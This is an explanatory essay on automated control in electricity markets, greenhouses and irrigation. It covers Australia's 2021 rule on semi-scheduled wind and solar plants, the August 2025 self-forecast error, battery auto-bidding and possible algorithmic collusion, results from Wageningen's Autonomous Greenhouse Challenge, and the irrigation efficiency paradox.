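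The solar farm in the table shows why an owner might do this. Running for one five-minute interval costs it $400\times30/12=\$1{,}000$. If it raised its offer above zero, AEMO would have the wind farm supply the 400 MW instead from the next interval. The frequency would stay steady, but the solar farm would still pay to run for the current interval. If it switches off immediately, it saves most of the $1,000 and leaves the grid 400 MW short. The wind farm has 500 MW to spare, but its cap prevents it from filling the gap.

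Until October 2021, the incentive could last longer than one interval, because the market paid each plant the average of six five-minute prices. If one of those prices was the market's floor of −$1,000 and the other five were $30, the average was about −$142. A 100 MW farm would have paid roughly $7,100 to run for that half hour, even though the price was positive for 25 of the 30 minutes.

A wind or solar farm could also offer its power at a very low price, which almost guaranteed it a place in the dispatch, and then switch off if the price turned out to be negative, while coal and gas plants had to keep to their targets. The AEMC concluded that this gave wind and solar farms a commercial advantage that their technology didn't justify.

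The objective in these cases is the farm's revenue, which the grid's frequency barely affects. AEMO charged plants for some of the cost of reserves, based on how much their deviations contributed to the need for reserves. But the AER found that these charges gave farms no material reason to follow their instructions.

Owners could switch off their farms by hand or leave it to software. The AER warned in 2020 that the effect on the grid would grow if more owners adopted dispatch software that changed a farm's output without an instruction from AEMO. Such software can simply follow a fixed rule that stops the plant when the price falls below zero, without learning from data. If many farms use the same threshold, they stop at the same time, just as car chargers start together when a cheap tariff begins.

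### How strong was the evidence?

The AER reported that the unannounced cuts were using up regulation reserves, making price forecasts less accurate and contributing to poorer frequency control. The case for a new rule also included a count of how often South Australian wind and solar farms changed output by more than 20 MW within a single interval when the price was negative.

That count is hard to interpret, because output can change quickly at a negative price for other reasons. Prices tend to be negative when there is a lot of wind and sun, so farms then have more output to lose. A lull in the wind can push a 300 MW wind farm past the 20 MW threshold, which is only 7% of its capacity. Turbines also shut down automatically in very strong winds, when the price is likely to be low anyway. AEMO may have capped the farm because a power line was full, or the farm may have been helping to correct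 the frequency, which the rules allow.

An analyst would have to rule out other causes in each interval before attributing a change in a wind farm's output to the price. The case is convincing if output falls to zero within minutes of a negative price, in steady wind and with no cap or rebid on record, but a drop from 250 to 225 MW is not convincing by itself. The large, fast cuts to zero and the 20 MW changes were both measured in operation, but a simple count can't show how many of those changes were responses to price.

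In its request for a new rule, the AER described the problem as emerging and not yet major, and based much of its argument on the expected growth of wind and solar power. Semi-scheduled plants made up about 8,700 MW, or roughly 16%, of the market's generating capacity in June 2020. The AER put their share at about 20% in September 2020, counting plants still being commissioned, and at 56% by 2035. The reserves could absorb these plants' output cuts in 2020, but might be overwhelmed by them once the market had several times as much wind and solar power.

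### The 2021 rule

One remedy AER considered was raising the charges for causing deviations, which would have made frequency control part of the farms' objective by putting a price on it. But this would have required a major overhaul of how the charges work, and might have had side effects of its own. AER also considered refusing to register farms with systems or procedures for responding to the price in this way, but judged this impractical and pointed out that an operator could still reduce a farm's output by hand. Another option was to abolish the semi-scheduled category and treat wind and solar farms like coal plants, which would have required special arrangements for the weather.

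Since April 12, 2021, a semi-scheduled plant has had to comply with its dispatch target in every interval, and it may depart from the target only because of the wind or sun available. When AEMO has set a cap, the plant may not exceed it, however much wind or sun there is.

| Situation | Before April 2021 | Since April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud passes over and output falls | Allowed | Allowed |
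| The price is negative and the farm cuts output without a new instruction | Allowed | Not allowed |
| There is no cap and the sun is stronger than forecast | Farm may exceed its target | Farm may exceed its target |
| AEMO sets a cap and the sun is stronger than forecast | Farm must stay below the cap | Farm must stay below the cap |

Owners can still avoid negative prices by rebidding and waiting for a new target. The rule therefore exposes them to negative prices for at most a few minutes each time, and it gives AEMO enough notice of the change to call on another plant. AEMC expected customers to benefit too, because AEMO could buy fewer reserves and leave narrower safety margins on the lines between states, which lets cheaper power through.

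Owners needed little new equipment to comply. AEMC gave them 32 days to rewrite their procedures, brief staff and disable any automated systems that made the unannounced cuts. The rule applies to the plant's output, whether a person, a fixed-rule program or a learned program reduces it.

The loss of frequency control was a side effect, as in the earlier cases, because owners wanted to avoid paying and did not care about the frequency. After the AER published its issues paper in June 2020, any owner who read it and carried on was making a trade-off in which most of the cost fell on other people.

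### Thirty-four plants at zero

The rule made AEMO's targets more dependable, but a wind or solar farm's target is only as reliable as the forecast used to set it. AEMO has its own forecasting systems for wind and solar power. Owners may instead submit their own forecasts, called self-forecasts, which some buy from specialist companies.

On August 19, 2025, one such company updated its software. For the next half hour, around midday, AEMO's systems received forecasts of zero output for 34 solar and wind plants, most of which kept generating. AEMO put the resulting surplus at about 1,550 MW in its formal notice of the error, which McArdle (2025) reproduces in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*. Paul McArdle heads Global-Roam, which makes electricity market software and publishes the news site WattClarity.

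The frequency rose because the forecasts were too low. AEMO's program treated the 34 plants as if they could produce nothing, so it instructed other plants to generate more, and the grid received power from both groups. WattClarity's *Unit deviations from target on Tuesday 19th August 2025* (2025) also attributes the high frequency to plants that generated more than their dispatch targets.

WattClarity's *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike* (2025) reconstructs the event from market data and frequency readings:

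| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:44 | Frequency is 50.03 Hz |
| 11:45 to 11:55 | Forecast solar availability falls from 5,167 to 3,406 MW |
| 11:52:44 | Frequency passes 50.15 Hz and leaves the normal band |
| 12:05:28 | Frequency peaks at 50.209 Hz |
| 12:10 | AEMO's requirement for reserves that can lower output is 400 MW, up from the usual 210 |
| 12:11:08 | Frequency returns to the normal band |
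| 12:15 | Solar forecasts are back to their earlier level |

WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025) quotes AEMO's own figures, which are almost the same. They give a peak of 50.21 Hz at 12:06 and 1,139 seconds (19 minutes) before the frequency settled within the band. Some accounts mention half an hour, which is roughly how long the forecasts were wrong.

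The reported sizes differ more. Forecast availability fell by about 1,760 MW for solar and 100 MW for wind. AEMO's quarterly report puts the largest gap between output and targets at about 1,700 MW, and its later notice gives 1,550 MW. These figures measure slightly different things. The fall in the forecasts includes any real change in the weather, and some plants may have reduced their output to follow their new targets or in response to the high frequency.

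In the illustrative grid above, a sudden surplus of 1,550 MW would have pushed the frequency out of the band in a third of a second if nothing had responded. In the actual event it took several minutes, because the surplus grew gradually as the replacement plants ramped up, and other plants automatically lowered their output as the frequency rose. AEMO's account mentions no blackout or damaged equipment.

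### Why the plants kept generating

According to McArdle, AEMO had not capped these plants, so their targets of zero were only forecasts of what the weather would allow, not orders to stop. The 2021 rule lets an uncapped farm exceed its target when the sun is stronger than forecast, as it would have seemed to be from the farm. Whether the rule applies when a software error made the forecast wrong is a legal question, but its purpose was to make farms use the wind and sun they had.

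If all 34 plants had shut down to match their targets, supply would have stayed much closer to demand, but the market would have wasted about 1,550 MW of solar and wind power for up to half an hour and paid other plants to replace it. The plants' actual response in effect avoided that financial loss but caused a physical disturbance, though nobody chose this trade-off.

There was still a financial cost, because AEMO's program was buying power it didn't need. McArdle suggests that some plant owners might be entitled to compensation. For example, plants that automatically cut output to hold the frequency down lost sales at attractive prices.

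### The fallback that waited for a missing forecast

AEMO's systems automatically switched to AEMO's own forecasts once the company noticed its error and withdrew its self-forecasts. This fallback worked only when self-forecasts were missing. The systems had accepted the company's forecasts of zero at noon because zero is a valid forecast, and is correct for a solar farm every night.

A comparison with each plant's current output could have exposed the error within one interval. A solar farm producing 100 MW at 11:45 is very unlikely to be producing nothing at 11:50, and 34 plants in different places are even less likely to stop together. Such a check could wrongly flag a farm that really has tripped off, which must be able to report zero immediately. Checking only for many of one supplier's plants falling to zero together would avoid most of these false alarms.

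AEMO took several other steps:

- During the event it raised the requirement for regulation reserves, as the table shows.
- Afterwards it kept the affected plants on its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the risk had passed.
- It asked the Reliability Panel, the body that sets the market's frequency standards, to consider a standard for events of this kind, since the existing ones don't cover them.

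The company changed how it releases software. AEMO also reported on the event as a reviewable operating incident (WattClarity, *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch*, 2025).

AEMO's notice and quarterly report don't describe how the company made its forecasts, so it is unclear whether they came from a model trained on data. Many solar forecasts do, but AEMO attributes the zeros to a software update, which can break a simple formula as easily as a neural network. The event is therefore weak evidence about learned systems. It was also a malfunction rather than a side effect, because the forecasts failed at the job they were designed for.

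The incident is better evidence about the effects of sharing a supplier. The owners of 34 plants had each decided separately, and probably sensibly, to buy forecasts. A fault at one plant would have caused an error of about 46 MW on average, well within the grid's regulation reserves. Because the plants shared a supplier, one software release affected them all, and the combined error was more than seven times the reserve AEMO usually kept for lowering output.

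### Batteries and automatic rebids

Grid batteries make money by charging when power is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. A program that runs one has to solve a problem like

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t p_t\,(d_t-c_t)\,\Delta t\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=s_t+(\eta\,c_t-d_t)\,\Delta t,\qquad 0\le s_t\le S.$$

Here $p_t$ is the price, $c_t$ and $d_t$ are the rates of charging and discharging, $\eta$ is the share of energy left after storage losses, $s_t$ is the energy stored, and $S$ is the battery's capacity. Energy sold now is not available later, so every new price forecast can change the best plan. A coal plant can leave the same offer in place for hours, but a battery may have reason to rebid every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

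*Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services*, an August 2026 compliance bulletin from the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), reports that automated systems now make the vast majority of rebids from batteries and renewable plants. The AER links the growth in automated bidding to new technologies, more companies in the market and the move to five-minute payments. It defines auto-bidding as the use of a computer algorithm with pre-defined instructions or rules to set at least one part of a bid "with little or no human intervention". That part may be the price, the amount, the timing or the decision to bid at all.

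The definition fits a bidding program that follows written rules better than one trained by reinforcement learning, whose rules come from training. The AER doesn't separate the two kinds, so its count of rebids doesn't show how common learned programs are.

A bad bid can leave the grid short of power. Suppose a 100 MW battery has 5 MWh left, but its bidding program uses an old reading and offers full power for the next five-minute interval. That would take 8.3 MWh, so the battery runs out after three minutes and the grid is suddenly 100 MW short. Promised reserves can fail in the same way, and AEMO would find out only when it needed them. The market's rules require every plant to be able to deliver what it bids, so a bidding program needs an accurate reading of the stored energy and needs to treat it as a hard limit.

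Batteries sometimes miss their targets. WattClarity reported large deviations at the Waratah battery in New South Wales on several days in August 2025, and those on August 29 apparently pushed the grid's frequency the wrong way. The cause could as easily be the battery's controls or communications as its bids, so the deviations aren't evidence against auto-bidding.

### High prices without an agreement

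Automated bids can also harm customers without affecting the grid's frequency. If bidding programs push prices up, AEMO still balances supply with demand, but customers pay more for the same electricity.

Suppose demand is 1,000 MW and other plants supply 900 MW of it at $80 or less per megawatt-hour. Either of two 100 MW batteries could supply the rest. Selling a megawatt-hour costs a battery $100, mostly in lost revenue from selling that power later, and the next plant's offer price is $300. If the batteries keep undercutting each other, the price falls to near $100 and they make almost no profit. If both are offered at $299, each supplies 50 MW at that price.

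| What the batteries do | Price ($ per MWh) | Profit of battery A in five minutes | Profit of battery B in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete hard | about 100 | about $0 | about $0 |
| Both ask $299 | 299 | $829 | $829 |
| A asks $298, B asks $299 | 298 | $1,650 | $0 |

Undercutting earns battery A an extra $821 in the first interval. If B's program responds in the next interval and the two then compete hard, A loses $829 in every interval after that. After ten minutes, A has lost more than it gained, so two programs that each maximize long-run revenue could both keep bidding $299 without any contact between their owners. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. If B's owner adjusted its bids by hand once an hour, A would gain $821 in each of twelve intervals before B responded, and the high price would be much harder to sustain.

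The high price applies to all 1,000 MW, so buyers pay about $199,000 an hour more than under hard competition. The batteries receive a tenth of that, and the rest goes to plants that did nothing to raise the price. AEMO could not detect the change from its frequency readings, because the batteries together still supply 100 MW.

The example is simplified. Real markets have more than two sellers, demand changes constantly, and a battery operator who holds out for $299 may find a better hour to sell in anyway. High offers can also be a legitimate response to scarcity. An operator whose battery holds one hour of energy should ask for a high price at 4 p.m. if they expect a shortage at 6 p.m., and saving the energy for the shortage helps the grid. A regulator who sees only the offers would find it hard to tell these motives apart. The risk is inferred from how the market and bidding systems work,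 and the AER's bulletin warns companies about it without reporting a case.

One defense of the software is that it only carries out a strategy people chose, so any collusion would have to be between those people. This is convincing for a program with written price rules, because somebody chose the rules and can be asked why, but less so for a program told only to maximize revenue. In the example, neither owner needs to have intended a price of $299, or even to know that the other battery's responses keep it there.

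The bulletin addresses this partly by insisting that bids be independent. The AER expects a supplier's bids for each company to reflect that company's own equipment, portfolio and commercial aims, and it reminds companies that cartels, bid rigging and other concerted practices can bring criminal or civil penalties. Independence matters most when competitors use the same supplier, because the supplier could use what it learns from one client's bids to set another's. The two programs in the example have different suppliers and share no information beyond market prices, and it isn't clear that cartel law, which mainly covers dealings between businesses, would apply to them.

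### What AER expects from companies that use auto-bidding

Under the bulletin, a company remains responsible for every bid made in its name, whether a person, its own software or a supplier made it. A supplier can also be liable if it was involved in a breach. The AER advises companies to investigate a software supplier before signing a contract, adapt the software to their own plant and keep checking it afterwards. It also advises them to follow the supplier's updates and technical problems and to have a plan for when the service fails. This advice covers self-forecasts as well as bids, and it would have applied to the 34 plants of August 2025.

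The AER considers automated bidding riskier when bids go straight to AEMO and the company can't check or change them. The AER doesn't ban this closed-loop control or require a person to approve each bid, which would be hard to do every five minutes. A company would probably use a second program that blocks bids outside certain limits, as Google's data centers do with cooling settings, and alerts a person when it does. Such a filter can catch an offer of power that the battery doesn't have, but it would allow an ordinary bid such as an offer of $299.

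The market's rules require companies to keep records of the reasons for their rebids. For automated rebids, the AER suggests recording the instructions the program was following, what triggered the rebid and the thresholds involved. The software's own logs are enough if they capture the inputs, decision logic and output of each decision.

These logs would settle many of the questions raised by the unannounced cuts of 2020. If a log records a trigger at $0 and a price of −$5, investigators don't need weather data to work out whether output fell because the wind dropped. The logs are less informative for a learned program, which may make its decisions using a network with thousands of weights. If the company had kept the version of the network that made the bid, an investigator could rerun it on the logged inputs and see how the bid changes when a competitor's price changes. The bulletin has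 no legal force, so its suggestions about records won't bind anyone until the AER amends its formal guideline on rebidding.

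## Greenhouses run by algorithms

The owner of a heated greenhouse buys electricity for lamps, fuel for heating and CO₂ to speed up growth, and sells the harvest. A controller can therefore be set to maximize profit, as a battery's bidding program is. Since 2018, Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has tested this in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a contest in which international teams grow real crops by remote control. The university meters what each team uses and publishes the results, including those from crops that did badly. The yields, profits and resource figures below were measured in these trials. Each team had only one small compartment, so luck may explain some of the differences between teams.

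### What the controllers set

Each compartment covers 96 m². Every five minutes, a team's program can send new setpoints to an ordinary greenhouse computer, which operates the equipment. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) lists the setpoints in the first contest: air and pipe temperatures, roof vents, humidity, lamps, CO₂ concentration, the time between waterings, and two movable screens, one to keep heat in and one to block light.

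These settings affect each other. Plants need both light and CO₂ to grow, so extra CO₂ helps growth more in bright light. Lamps also give off heat, and opening the vents to remove it lets out CO₂.

| Setting | Benefit to the crop | What the contest charged for | Possible effect without a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | More growth | Electricity | Light escaping at night |
| Heating | Warmth and drier air | Heat | Emissions from the fuel |
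| CO₂ dosing | More growth | CO₂ | Gas escaping through the vents |
| Irrigation | Water and nutrients | Water, in the first two contests | Nutrients in drained water |

### Growers' rules inside the programs

The five teams in 2018 used different methods, and people still made many of the decisions. Team iGrow trained its controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator before using it in the greenhouse. The Croperators used a crop model for the long-term plan and a neural network for the setpoints. Sonoma, the winner, designed a reinforcement-learning system but had too little time for it to keep learning, so the team relied on a policy it had written by hand from expert knowledge. All the teams added expert rules to correct extreme settings, and all but The Croperators also used expert rules for decisions such as leaf pruning. Greenhouse staff did the pruning and harvesting.

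People also took part in every team's decisions in the second contest, as Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020) report in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*. The early results therefore compare growers with teams of people and software. The winning team, Automatoes, used a form of model-predictive control that makes its predictions from recorded data.

The organizers later made it harder for teams to intervene. In the 2022 lettuce contest, they charged a team €1 per square meter for each manual intervention, and in 2024 they locked teams out of their own software from September 15 until harvest.

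### Cucumbers in 2018

Net profit made up 50% of the 2018 score, a jury's opinion of the algorithm made up 30%, and the energy, CO₂, water and pesticide used per kilogram of cucumbers made up 20%. Experienced Dutch growers ran a sixth compartment for comparison.

| Team | Net profit (€/m²) | Electricity (kWh/kg) | Heating cost (€/m²) | CO₂ (kg/kg) | Water (L/kg) | Labor cost (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
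| Sonoma | 24.78 | 3.59 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 4.91 | 9.47 |
| Growers | 21.18 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 5.52 | 8.32 |
| iGrow | 20.03 | 3.12 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 5.89 | 8.85 |
| The Croperators | 17.15 | 3.82 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 5.98 | 9.48 |
| AiCU | 15.10 | 3.17 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 7.62 | 10.03 |
| deep_greens | 7.38 | 4.39 | 2.92 | 0.47 | 5.87 | 8.73 |

Only Sonoma beat the growers. It made 17% more profit and harvested 6% more top-grade cucumbers, mainly by running the lamps more. It used 19% more electricity per kilogram, but less heat and water. The growers used little artificial light at first because they believed this would prepare the plants for autumn.

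The profits look high because the contest left out equipment and other capital costs, which were the same for everyone.

### The same harvest with dearer electricity

Hemming and colleagues note that Sonoma's lighting paid off partly because electricity was cheap. iGrow harvested about 36 kg of cucumbers per square meter and spent €8.68 on electricity, which suggests the contest's electricity price was about €0.077 per kWh. By 2024, the price was €0.20 or €0.30 depending on the time of day, according to *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

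If the 2018 electricity price had been three times as high, about €0.23, and nothing else had changed, a team with profit $\Pi$ and electricity cost $E$ in the contest would have had a profit of $\Pi-2E$ instead.

| Team | Electricity cost in 2018 (€/m²) | Profit in 2018 (€/m²) | Profit at triple the electricity price (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growers | 8.89 | 21.18 | 3.40 |
| Sonoma | 10.97 | 24.78 | 2.84 |
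| iGrow | 8.68 | 20.03 | 2.67 |
| AiCU | 7.04 | 15.10 | 1.02 |
| The Croperators | 10.91 | 17.15 | −4.67 |
| deep_greens | 9.35 | 7.38 | −11.32 |

The growers move into first place, and AiCU overtakes The Croperators. The growers draw level with Sonoma when the price has risen by a factor of

$$1+\frac{24.78-21.18}{10.97-8.89}\approx2.73,$$

or to about €0.21 per kWh. If heat also costs three times as much, the order stays the same, but the growers lead by only €0.20.

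Sonoma would lead again if cucumber prices also rose by 10%, because it earned more from its harvest. Its team would also have used the lamps less if electricity had been more expensive. The table therefore shows how prices affect the results of one fixed way of growing, not how a profit-seeking controller would respond to new prices.

Such a controller responds to the price of electricity but not to any harm that the price leaves out. Adding a charge for such harm to the objective doesn't always change which strategy is most profitable. Sonoma's extra €2.08 of electricity comes to about 27 kWh per square meter, which adds nearly 11 kg of CO₂ if generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kg. Sonoma's lead in profit was €3.60, so, ignoring its small saving in heat, a charge on these emissions would have put the growers ahead only if it exceeded about €330 a tonne.

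### Cherry tomatoes in 2019 and 2020

All five teams beat the growers in the second contest, which ran from December to May.

| Team | Net profit (€/m²) | Heat (MJ/kg) | Electricity (kWh/kg) | CO₂ (kg/kg) | Water (L/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatoes | 6.86 | 12.9 | 18.7 | 0.63 | 25.0 |
| AiCU | 6.27 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 0.74 | 25.2 |
| DIGILOG | 3.59 | 12.8 | 24.0 | 0.72 | 27.9 |
| IUA.CAAS | 3.35 | 25.9 | 17.7 | 0.56 | 26.9 |
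| The Automators | 3.19 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 0.87 | 25.9 |
| Growers | 3.10 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 0.60 | 27.4 |

The growers had one of the largest harvests, but they used more than twice as much heat per kilogram as Automatoes, which saved heat by tolerating humid air and opening the vents less. Near the end, the growers doubled the number of stems per square meter to get more fruit. The contest charged for labor by the stem, so they had the highest labor cost, which reduced their profit. Automatoes' lead over the growers is large enough to take seriously, but The Automators' lead was only nine cents.

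These results depend even more on cheap electricity than the cucumber results do. The contest charged €0.04 or €0.08 per kWh, and every compartment used at least 227 kWh per square meter. At the lower 2024 rate of €0.20, that electricity would have cost more than €45 per square meter, while no team sold more than €37.22 worth of tomatoes per square meter.

### Vented gas, night light and drained water

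Much of the CO₂ that growers add escapes when the vents are open. In 2018 deep_greens dosed the most CO₂ but didn't reach high concentrations because of the way it ventilated. Nobody measured the escaping gas, but the tomato results allow an estimate. A kilogram of tomatoes contained about 90 g of dry matter. If 40% of that was carbon, the fruit took up about 130 g of CO₂, while the teams dosed 560 to 870 g per kilogram of tomatoes. Even if the stems and leaves took up the same amount as the fruit, more than half of the gas escaped. The climate effect depends on where the CO₂ came from, since capturing it from an exhaust that would exist anyway adds no emissions.

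At the contest's prices, teams had little reason to avoid this waste. Hemming and colleagues simulated smaller CO₂ doses and found that The Automators could have lost up to €1.80 worth of tomatoes per square meter. That is nearly twice what the team spent on CO₂ all season, which was about €0.94 per square meter at €0.08 per kilogram. The price rose to €0.20 per kilogram for anything above 12 kg per square meter. The Automators, the heaviest users, stopped at 11.7 kg, though that may be a coincidence.

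Cheap electricity at night encourages teams to run the lamps then. In 2024 the lower rate applied on weekdays from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Local light pollution rules required a closed blackout screen from 8 p.m. to midnight, which covers only one of those hours. A controller could increase profit by running the lamps after midnight with the screen open, for instance to let out heat, and light would then escape. This is an inference from the prices and the rule, as the contest papers report no measurements of escaping light.

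Water that drains from the roots carries fertilizer. On an open field this water may reach groundwater, but the contest greenhouses collected it. In the tomato contest, staff supplied 533 to 832 liters per square meter. The plants took up 334 to 537 liters, and the rest went back for reuse. The contest therefore provides no evidence on discharge from greenhouses that don't recycle water.

A separate trial by the university addressed that problem for chrysanthemums, which growers usually plant in soil. According to Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues, in *AGROS*, controlling irrigation with soil-moisture sensors prevented drainage without affecting stem length or weight. The team grew the plants in containers, so it could measure the drained water directly.

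Water had no price in the 2024 contest, and the teams gave between 37 and 93 mL per pot per day. The score still discouraged overwatering somewhat, because it rewarded fruit with more dry matter, and the team that watered most had the most watery tomatoes.

### Crowded lettuces and tomatoes

In the two later contests, the cost of space mattered more than the cost of heat or CO₂. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) reports fixed costs of €6.41 to €9.64 per square meter in the deciding round of the lettuce contest, while heat, electricity and CO₂ together cost less than €1. Teams could spread the fixed costs over more plants by spacing the plants closely.

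Crowding reduced profits in this contest because deformed lettuces earned nothing. MondayLettuce, which grew its lettuces most densely, lost €0.47 per square meter. The winner, Koala, made €5.93 by using no lamps and little CO₂ while keeping most of its lettuces in the top grade. A reference compartment made €4.64, more than the other four teams. One of those teams, DigitalCucumbers, finished below the reference only because it was charged €3 for interventions. Without such charges, it would have made €6.39 and Koala €6.92.

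In 2024 the crop was dwarf tomatoes in pots. Buyers mainly value such plants as ornaments, but the organizers had no objective way to score appearance, so they scored the weight and quality of the ripe fruit. Team IDEAS kept its plants closest together and won with €0.34 per square meter per day, nearly twice the runner-up's €0.18. HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* calls this an all-or-nothing strategy.

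Staff found the winning plants so entangled that they were hard to separate. Maree and colleagues also saw yellow lower leaves and thin, unstable stems in several compartments. They call these side effects of high density and note that the objective didn't include them. This is the contest's clearest example of a side effect seen on real plants, though they didn't estimate its cost. A nursery selling the potted plants as ornaments might have made less from the winning crop.

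The 2024 results don't compare algorithms with growers. Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 4th edition* had announced that growers would run the reference compartment, but the organizers ran it with their own algorithm, which made €0.13.

### Failed waterings and late harvests

Deep_greens had the worst reported control failure. In October 2018 its remote connection broke down, and its plants received very little water for several days. The harvest fell and never caught up. The team had already spent heavily on heat and had blocked sunlight while running the lamps, so the failure explains only part of its low profit.

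A similar failure occurred in 2024, and it too was a malfunction rather than a side effect. Team Trigger's program used a scale under some of the pots to judge when to water. As staff spaced out the plants, they changed the number of pots on the scale, as instructed. This caused the program to stop watering, and the team had to step in.

Some failures happened because the programs lacked information. All five lettuce teams harvested 5 to 9 days after their plants reached the target weight, and all six tomato programs in 2024 were 5 to 11 days late. Cameras above the tomatoes couldn't see the lower fruit well. The scoring also penalized an early harvest more than a late one, so waiting was safer. Harvesting on the best day would have raised IDEAS's profit by an estimated 17%.

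The organizers limited both the programs and the people in 2024:

- The greenhouse computer carried out the setpoints within the capacity of the equipment, including a maximum rate of CO₂ dosing.
- The blackout screen had to be open from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. so that the bumblebees pollinating the crop could find their way back to the hive.
- Teams could ask to override their program, but the organizers agreed only if the whole crop was at risk or if something outside the team's control had affected it.
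- Staff inspected the plants and handled pest control.

As a fallback, some programs also sent setpoints for several days ahead, which kept the greenhouse running through short connection failures. Staff inspections covered things the programs could not monitor. One team harvested about ten days earlier than planned because of whiteflies, which its program had no data on.

### Growers against two controllers in 2023

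Experienced growers made more profit than two automatic controllers in a cucumber trial from January to May 2023, even though they spent the most, according to Dieleman, Elings and colleagues in *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*. The growers guided one greenhouse compartment, and each controller ran another. One controller had been trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The other used a digital twin, a simulation of the greenhouse and crop that the team updates with measurements, to test strategies and choose the best.

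Much of the difference in lamp use came from different estimates of how much crop the light would produce. The lamps produced 2.5 micromoles of light per joule, so a mole of light took about 0.11 kWh of electricity. That cost 3.3 cents at the off-peak price of €0.30 per kWh and 4.4 cents at the peak price of €0.40. The growers expected each mole to yield 25 g of cucumbers, worth 4.3 cents, so lighting at peak times almost paid for itself and they kept the lamps on. The digital twin team assumed 21 g, worth 3.6 cents, and ran the lamps at half power for many hours.

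The learned controller used the lamps about as much as the growers did, because its simulator also assumed a high yield per mole of light. But its crop grew less for the light it received. Dieleman and colleagues suspect that larger daily swings in temperature and light held back both automatically controlled crops, but they couldn't confirm the cause.

The trial's high energy prices date from the peak of the energy crisis in late 2022. The team also raised the price of a cucumber to €0.65, because no greenhouse could have made money otherwise. The ranking might differ at other prices, as it did when the 2018 contest was repriced.

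### Commercial use in 2025 and 2026

Commercial greenhouses have long had computers that hold temperature and humidity at setpoints, but growers usually choose the setpoints. In 2025 Maree and colleagues wrote that automatic control of climate and irrigation was becoming feasible for commercial use. Companies are already involved in the research. The team that won the lettuce contest included the start-up Koidra and researchers from Cornell and Rutgers, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouses 3rd edition*. The team's captain had also led the Sonoma team.

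The university's trial results are more independent than a vendor's own figures, though companies help pay for the trials. The trials take place in compartments much smaller than a commercial greenhouse. Their profit figures leave out many business costs, so a controller that does well in a trial might not pay for itself on a farm.

In January 2026 Wageningen University & Research began another cucumber trial with a digital twin, a learned controller and a group of growers. All three had to maximize the value of the cucumbers minus the cost of electricity, gas and CO₂, according to the university's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026). That objective doesn't count the cost of water or labor.

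The trial ended in May. The project's web page, Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II*, reports that the digital twin controlled climate and water effectively and that the growers' production went to plan. It gives no profit figures and no result for the learned controller. In the next trial, planned for 2027, growers will stay in control with support from the digital twin.

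## Irrigation and weed spraying on open fields

Staff at the Wageningen greenhouses collected and reused the water that drained from the roots. On an open field, drained water soaks into the ground, where it may refill an aquifer that other farmers pump from. Equipment or software that saves water on one farm can therefore leave less for its neighbors. Similarly, camera-guided weed sprayers save herbicide this season, but any weeds they miss can drop seeds that sprout in later years.

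### Where irrigation water goes

Over a growing season, the water that a farmer pumps onto a field splits into three parts:

$$W=T+E+R.$$

Of the irrigation water $W$, the crop takes up a part $T$ and releases it through its leaves. Another part, $E$, evaporates from wet soil and from droplets in the air without helping the crop. The rest, $R$, runs off or seeps down and may return to a river or aquifer. Irrigation efficiency is the share that the crop uses, $T/W$. If all of $R$ returns, the river basin loses only $T+E$, because others can pump $R$ again.

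Suppose a farmer waters 50 hectares with old sprinklers and then buys equipment that delivers water more precisely. The quantities below are in thousands of cubic meters a year.

| | Old sprinklers | New equipment, same land | New equipment, same pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped, $W$ | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| Used by the crop, $T$ | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| Evaporated without helping the crop, $E$ | 30 | 16 | 20 |
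| Returned to the aquifer, $R$ | 70 | 24 | 30 |
| Lost to the basin, $T+E$ | 230 | 216 | 270 |
| Irrigation efficiency | 67% | 83% | 83% |

If the farmer grows the same crop on the same land, metered pumping falls by 60,000 cubic meters, or 20%. The basin gains only 14,000, because the other 46,000 used to flow back into the aquifer. In the last column, the farmer waters a quarter more land and metered pumping stays the same as with the old sprinklers, but the basin loses 40,000 cubic meters more a year.

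How much water returns depends on the place. Seepage can take decades to reach a deep aquifer. Seepage that drains into the sea or salty groundwater can't be reused, so preventing it is a real saving. Drained water can also carry fertilizer and salt. Pumping less saves energy regardless of the effect on the aquifer.

Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, argue that governments often overlook this accounting. Irrigation takes about 70% of the water that people extract worldwide, and many governments support efficient equipment in the hope of leaving more for other uses. According to Grafton and colleagues, long-standing evidence shows that such equipment rarely has this effect. In a summary, coauthors Grafton, Perry and Williams list weaker river flow and less water reaching aquifers as the unintended results. Both can be very costly for other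 water users and can threaten wildlife along rivers.

### More pumping in western Kansas

Many farmers in western Kansas use center pivots, long pipes on wheels that turn around a fixed point and water a circle of land. On traditional machines, the sprinklers sit high on the pipe. More efficient machines have nozzles that hang close to the crop, so less water evaporates or blows away. State and national programs paid part of the cost of converting to the efficient design because officials expected farmers to use less groundwater.

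*Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell, 2014) found that converting to the new nozzles didn't reduce the amount of water applied to a given crop, and that total pumping rose. Chicago Policy Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Subsidized Irrigation Conservation* explains that farmers are likely to put the water and money they save into higher yields or crops that need more water unless their water rights are clearly defined.

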